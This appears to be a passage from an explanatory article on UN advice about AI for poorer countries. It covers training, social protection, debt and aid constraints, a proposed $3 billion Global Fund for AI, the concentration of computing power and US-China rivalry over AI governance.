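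Training could help people who lose work to AI, and firms that have AI but don't know how to use it well. The Panel reports that teachers who don't use AI most often say this is because they lack the knowledge and skills. But when the World Bank economist David McKenzie reviewed studies from developing countries in 2017, he found that vocational training helped only two or three in every hundred trainees into a job they would not otherwise have had.

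Training teachers may matter more than training job seekers. The Panel describes an experiment with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. Students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on mathematics practice than those without AI, and students with an AI tutor that gave hints did 127% better. On a later test, those who had relied on the chatbot did worse than those who had practised without AI, though the hints reduced this harm. A ministry that buys chatbot subscriptions for every school without preparing teachers could therefore lower results.

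Social protection would help people who lose income because of AI. Unemployment insurance misses most workers in poor countries because their jobs are informal, but cash payments can reach them. In 12 countries, early warnings of drought and other threats to food supplies triggered help such as cash payments. The Panel reports that families then ate better and sold fewer of their possessions. Job losses from AI would be harder to respond to, because satellites can help detect drought but can't identify who has lost work.

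Competition matters because a few suppliers could charge high prices. According to the Panel, one company has at least 80% of the world market at each of three steps in the AI supply chain: ASML in the most advanced lithography machines, TSMC in leading-edge chip production and Nvidia in AI chip design. Malawi's competition authority can do nothing about these companies, so this part of the advice is mainly for the United States, the European Union and a few Asian governments. But Malawi can license more mobile operators, which could make internet access cheaper.

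The evidence is thinnest for data governance and cybersecurity. The Panel counts more than 40 kinds of AI governance instruments, from laws to company codes of ethics, and finds that their effectiveness is rarely measured. The problem is still real, as when machine translation turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides" in Tigrinya, a language 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. A health ministry would need good local data and its own tests to catch such errors before they reach patients.

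### Can poorer countries pay?

In 2025 interest payments took 19.3% of government revenue in the least developed countries and 29.9% in Africa, according to UN DESA. A government that collected $150 a year per resident and spent 19.3% of it on interest would have $121 left for everything else, including schools, clinics and roads. Paying the poorest fifth of the population $5 a month each would cost $12 a year per resident, a tenth of what remains. Governments also have to repay the principal, so the full burden of debt is larger than the interest payments.

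Aid is shrinking too. In its mid-year update, UN DESA reports that aid fell by 6.1% in 2024 and 23.1% in 2025, and projects a further 5.8% fall in 2026. Together, these falls would cut annual aid by about 32% from its 2023 level. The main donor countries gave roughly $223 billion that year, so they would give about $70 billion less in 2026.

Poor countries are already far short of the money they need for purposes other than AI. UN DESA puts the yearly shortfall in financing for the Sustainable Development Goals at $4 trillion. A government that follows the UN's advice on AI would usually have to cut other spending, borrow more or find a donor.

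### Should electricity and schools come first?

World Bank economists say AI's benefits depend on electricity, internet connections and skills. The IMF estimates that AI could raise sub-Saharan Africa's output by about 4% over a decade "under the right conditions", according to Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. For someone with an income of $1,500, a 4% gain would be $60 a year by the end of that decade. That would be welcome, but it is too small to justify neglecting basics such as electricity.

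Basic investments are also safer. If AI proves less useful than people hope, a power line will still supply vaccine refrigerators and water pumps, while AI chips have few other uses.

But electricity does not guarantee growth either. *Experimental Evidence on the Economics of Rural Electrification* (2020), by the economists Kenneth Lee, Edward Miguel and Catherine Wolfram, describes an experiment that connected randomly chosen households in rural Kenya to the grid. These households used very little power, and the researchers found no meaningful gains in income, health or education in the first few years. Many families could not afford appliances. Governments may do better to start with places where clinics, schools and businesses are ready to use the power.

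Some AI work costs little but is unlikely to happen without public money, such as collecting recordings and translations in Chichewa. A poor country's government has good reason to pay for such data even before it has connected every village. It has much less reason to build its own large data centre, since it can rent computing power abroad.

### A fund for AI capacity

In 2024, UN member states asked the Secretary-General how voluntary contributions could pay for AI capacity in developing countries. The UN's reply, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025), proposes a Global Fund for AI with an initial $1–3 billion. The fund would prioritize countries with almost no AI capacity and help them acquire basic skills, data, computing power and a national strategy within two to four years.

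If the 92 countries the UN counts as least developed, landlocked or small island developing countries shared $3 billion equally, each would get only about $33 million. That would be enough for training, data sets and perhaps a small computing centre, but not for national power or phone networks. The UN expects the basic capacity to cost a similar amount in each country. At $33 million each, that would be about 25 cents per person in Ethiopia and more than $3,000 in Tuvalu.

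The proposal includes several unusual ways to raise money, most of them modelled on existing health programmes.

| Option | How it would work | Existing model |
|---|---|---|
| Company donations | Technology platforms give 0.01–0.05% of the value of certain transactions | A charge on airline tickets has raised over $2.5 billion since 2006 for Unitaid, a global health agency |
| AI development bonds | Investors provide money now, and donor governments repay them over many years | Bonds that nearly doubled the funding of Gavi, the vaccine alliance, in its first five years |
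| Debt cancellation | Creditors cancel debt if the borrower spends an equal amount on AI | – |

The airline charge is a discouraging example. It has raised about $130 million a year, so in almost two decades it has collected less than the $3 billion the UN wants for AI. In the countries that adopted it, passengers also had to pay it, whereas technology companies could decline to donate.

Bonds suit vaccines better than computers. A child vaccinated today may be protected for life, so it makes sense to spend future aid early. AI chips may be out of date in five years, while donors would still be paying for them after ten or twenty. Bonds would make more sense for power lines or university buildings.

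Debt cancellation with conditions may not help a government's budget. Suppose a country owes $50 million this year, and its creditor cancels the payment on condition that the country spends $50 million on AI. The government has no more money for clinics than before. If it was going to default, the deal leaves it worse off, because it must now spend $50 million that it would otherwise have kept.

At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for a $3 billion fund (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026). He described the sum as less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to the United Nations. That is true only of companies with revenue above $300 billion. Three billion dollars is also about 1% of what American AI companies raised from investors in 2025.

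Five months later, the Panel still described the fund as a proposal by Guterres. It is unclear whether any government or company has pledged money. Even the full $3 billion would replace less than a twentieth of the aid that poorer countries have lost each year since 2023.

Other organisations have promised more. In early 2025 a summit on AI in Africa resolved to set up a $60 billion fund. But the United Nations warned that several such announcements did not make clear where the money would come from. It also found that 48 vulnerable countries outside Africa might get nothing from the recent promises.

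One African programme has moved further. *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the African Development Bank and UNDP are starting work in five countries under their AI 10 Billion Initiative. The two organisations aim to "mobilise" at least $1 billion. Development banks often use this word for loans and private investment as well as grants, so some of the money may be loans that African borrowers must repay.

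### What the Scientific Panel found

The General Assembly created the Panel in 2025 to assess evidence on AI, not to recommend policies. Its members serve in a personal capacity. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026.

The Panel shares UN DESA's concern about inequality. It warns that without investment in skills, infrastructure and labour-market institutions, AI could widen inequality, displace workers and shift wealth from labour to capital. It also stresses that countries that rely on foreign AI may be able to use it but have little control over its standards and safeguards.

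Its most useful figures show that in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15% and all other countries had 10%. The figures are based on where the machines are, not who owns them, and exclude undisclosed clusters. Even so, they confirm that computing power is almost as concentrated in the United States as private AI investment is.

AI model production is a little less one-sided. American institutions released 59 notable models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and those in the rest of the world 13. China had a third of the models with about a seventh of the computing power. The count comes from Stanford HAI, which is also UN DESA's source on investment, so the two UN reports are not fully independent.

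The Panel expresses less certainty about who will gain from AI than the January report's executive summary does. It calls distribution "the unresolved core question" and finds that most economic evidence comes from rich countries, large firms and formal jobs. Policies based on this evidence may not suit the countries where two thirds of the world's workers live. The Panel also considers it too early to say whether time saved on individual tasks will make whole economies more productive.

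Some of the Panel's economic figures need careful reading. The Panel writes that economists expect AI to contribute about 1.2% a year to US total factor productivity by 2030, which would be eight times Arnon's average. But a footnote gives 1.2% as productivity growth from all causes. The footnote is probably right, since growth of that size would not be unusual for the United States even without AI.

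The executive summary also states that over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945. The body of the report gives the figure as roughly 60%, measured from 1940 and only for the United States. New kinds of work did appear there, but over almost eight decades, too slowly to be much help to a clerk who loses her job at 45.

### What governments want

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. It drew more than 3,000 people, including delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. Its main product was a co-chairs' summary that does not commit any government to spend money or share technology. Governments will meet again in New York in May 2027, informed by a new report from the Panel, according to Mila (2026), the Quebec AI institute that Bengio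 founded.

The co-chairs saw growing agreement that countries need the capacity to develop and govern AI as well as access to it, according to UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. But in the more than 1,500 written submissions organisers received beforehand, governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, according to ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency. Companies, researchers and campaigners may therefore put less pressure on rich countries to pay for it than the agreement suggests.

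Developing countries want more say and more resources. At a UN Security Council session in September, the Congolese foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, said that developing countries could not be reduced to "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, Dunya News reports. In its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, calls for a system in which everyone shares AI's benefits. It also wants governments to back their commitments with financing and measurable progress, neither of which is part of the January report's advice.

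Sharing computing power could save these countries money. Suppose ten countries each buy 500 AI chips and use them 20% of the time. On average, only 1,000 of the 5,000 chips are in use. A shared centre with 2,000 chips could meet their needs most of the time at less than half the cost. But the nine countries that don't host the centre would depend on the host to keep the power on and not to cut them off in a dispute.

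The US government has turned against a large UN role in AI. In March 2024 it led the General Assembly's first resolution on AI, which had more than 120 co-sponsors (Mills, 2026, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*). In September 2025 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council that the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. In February 2026 the United States voted against appointing the Panel, although two of its members are American. The United States has three quarters of the computing power in the largest known clusters, so it could do more than any other country to share computing power. Its opposition therefore makes a generous UN scheme unlikely.

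China is offering developing countries another forum. Its World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization started in July 2026 with 29 signatory countries, Mills reports. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* says China aims to use it to build an alternative structure for governing AI. Competition between the two powers could bring poorer countries better offers of training and equipment, but accepting one could tie a government to a single country's chips and cloud services.
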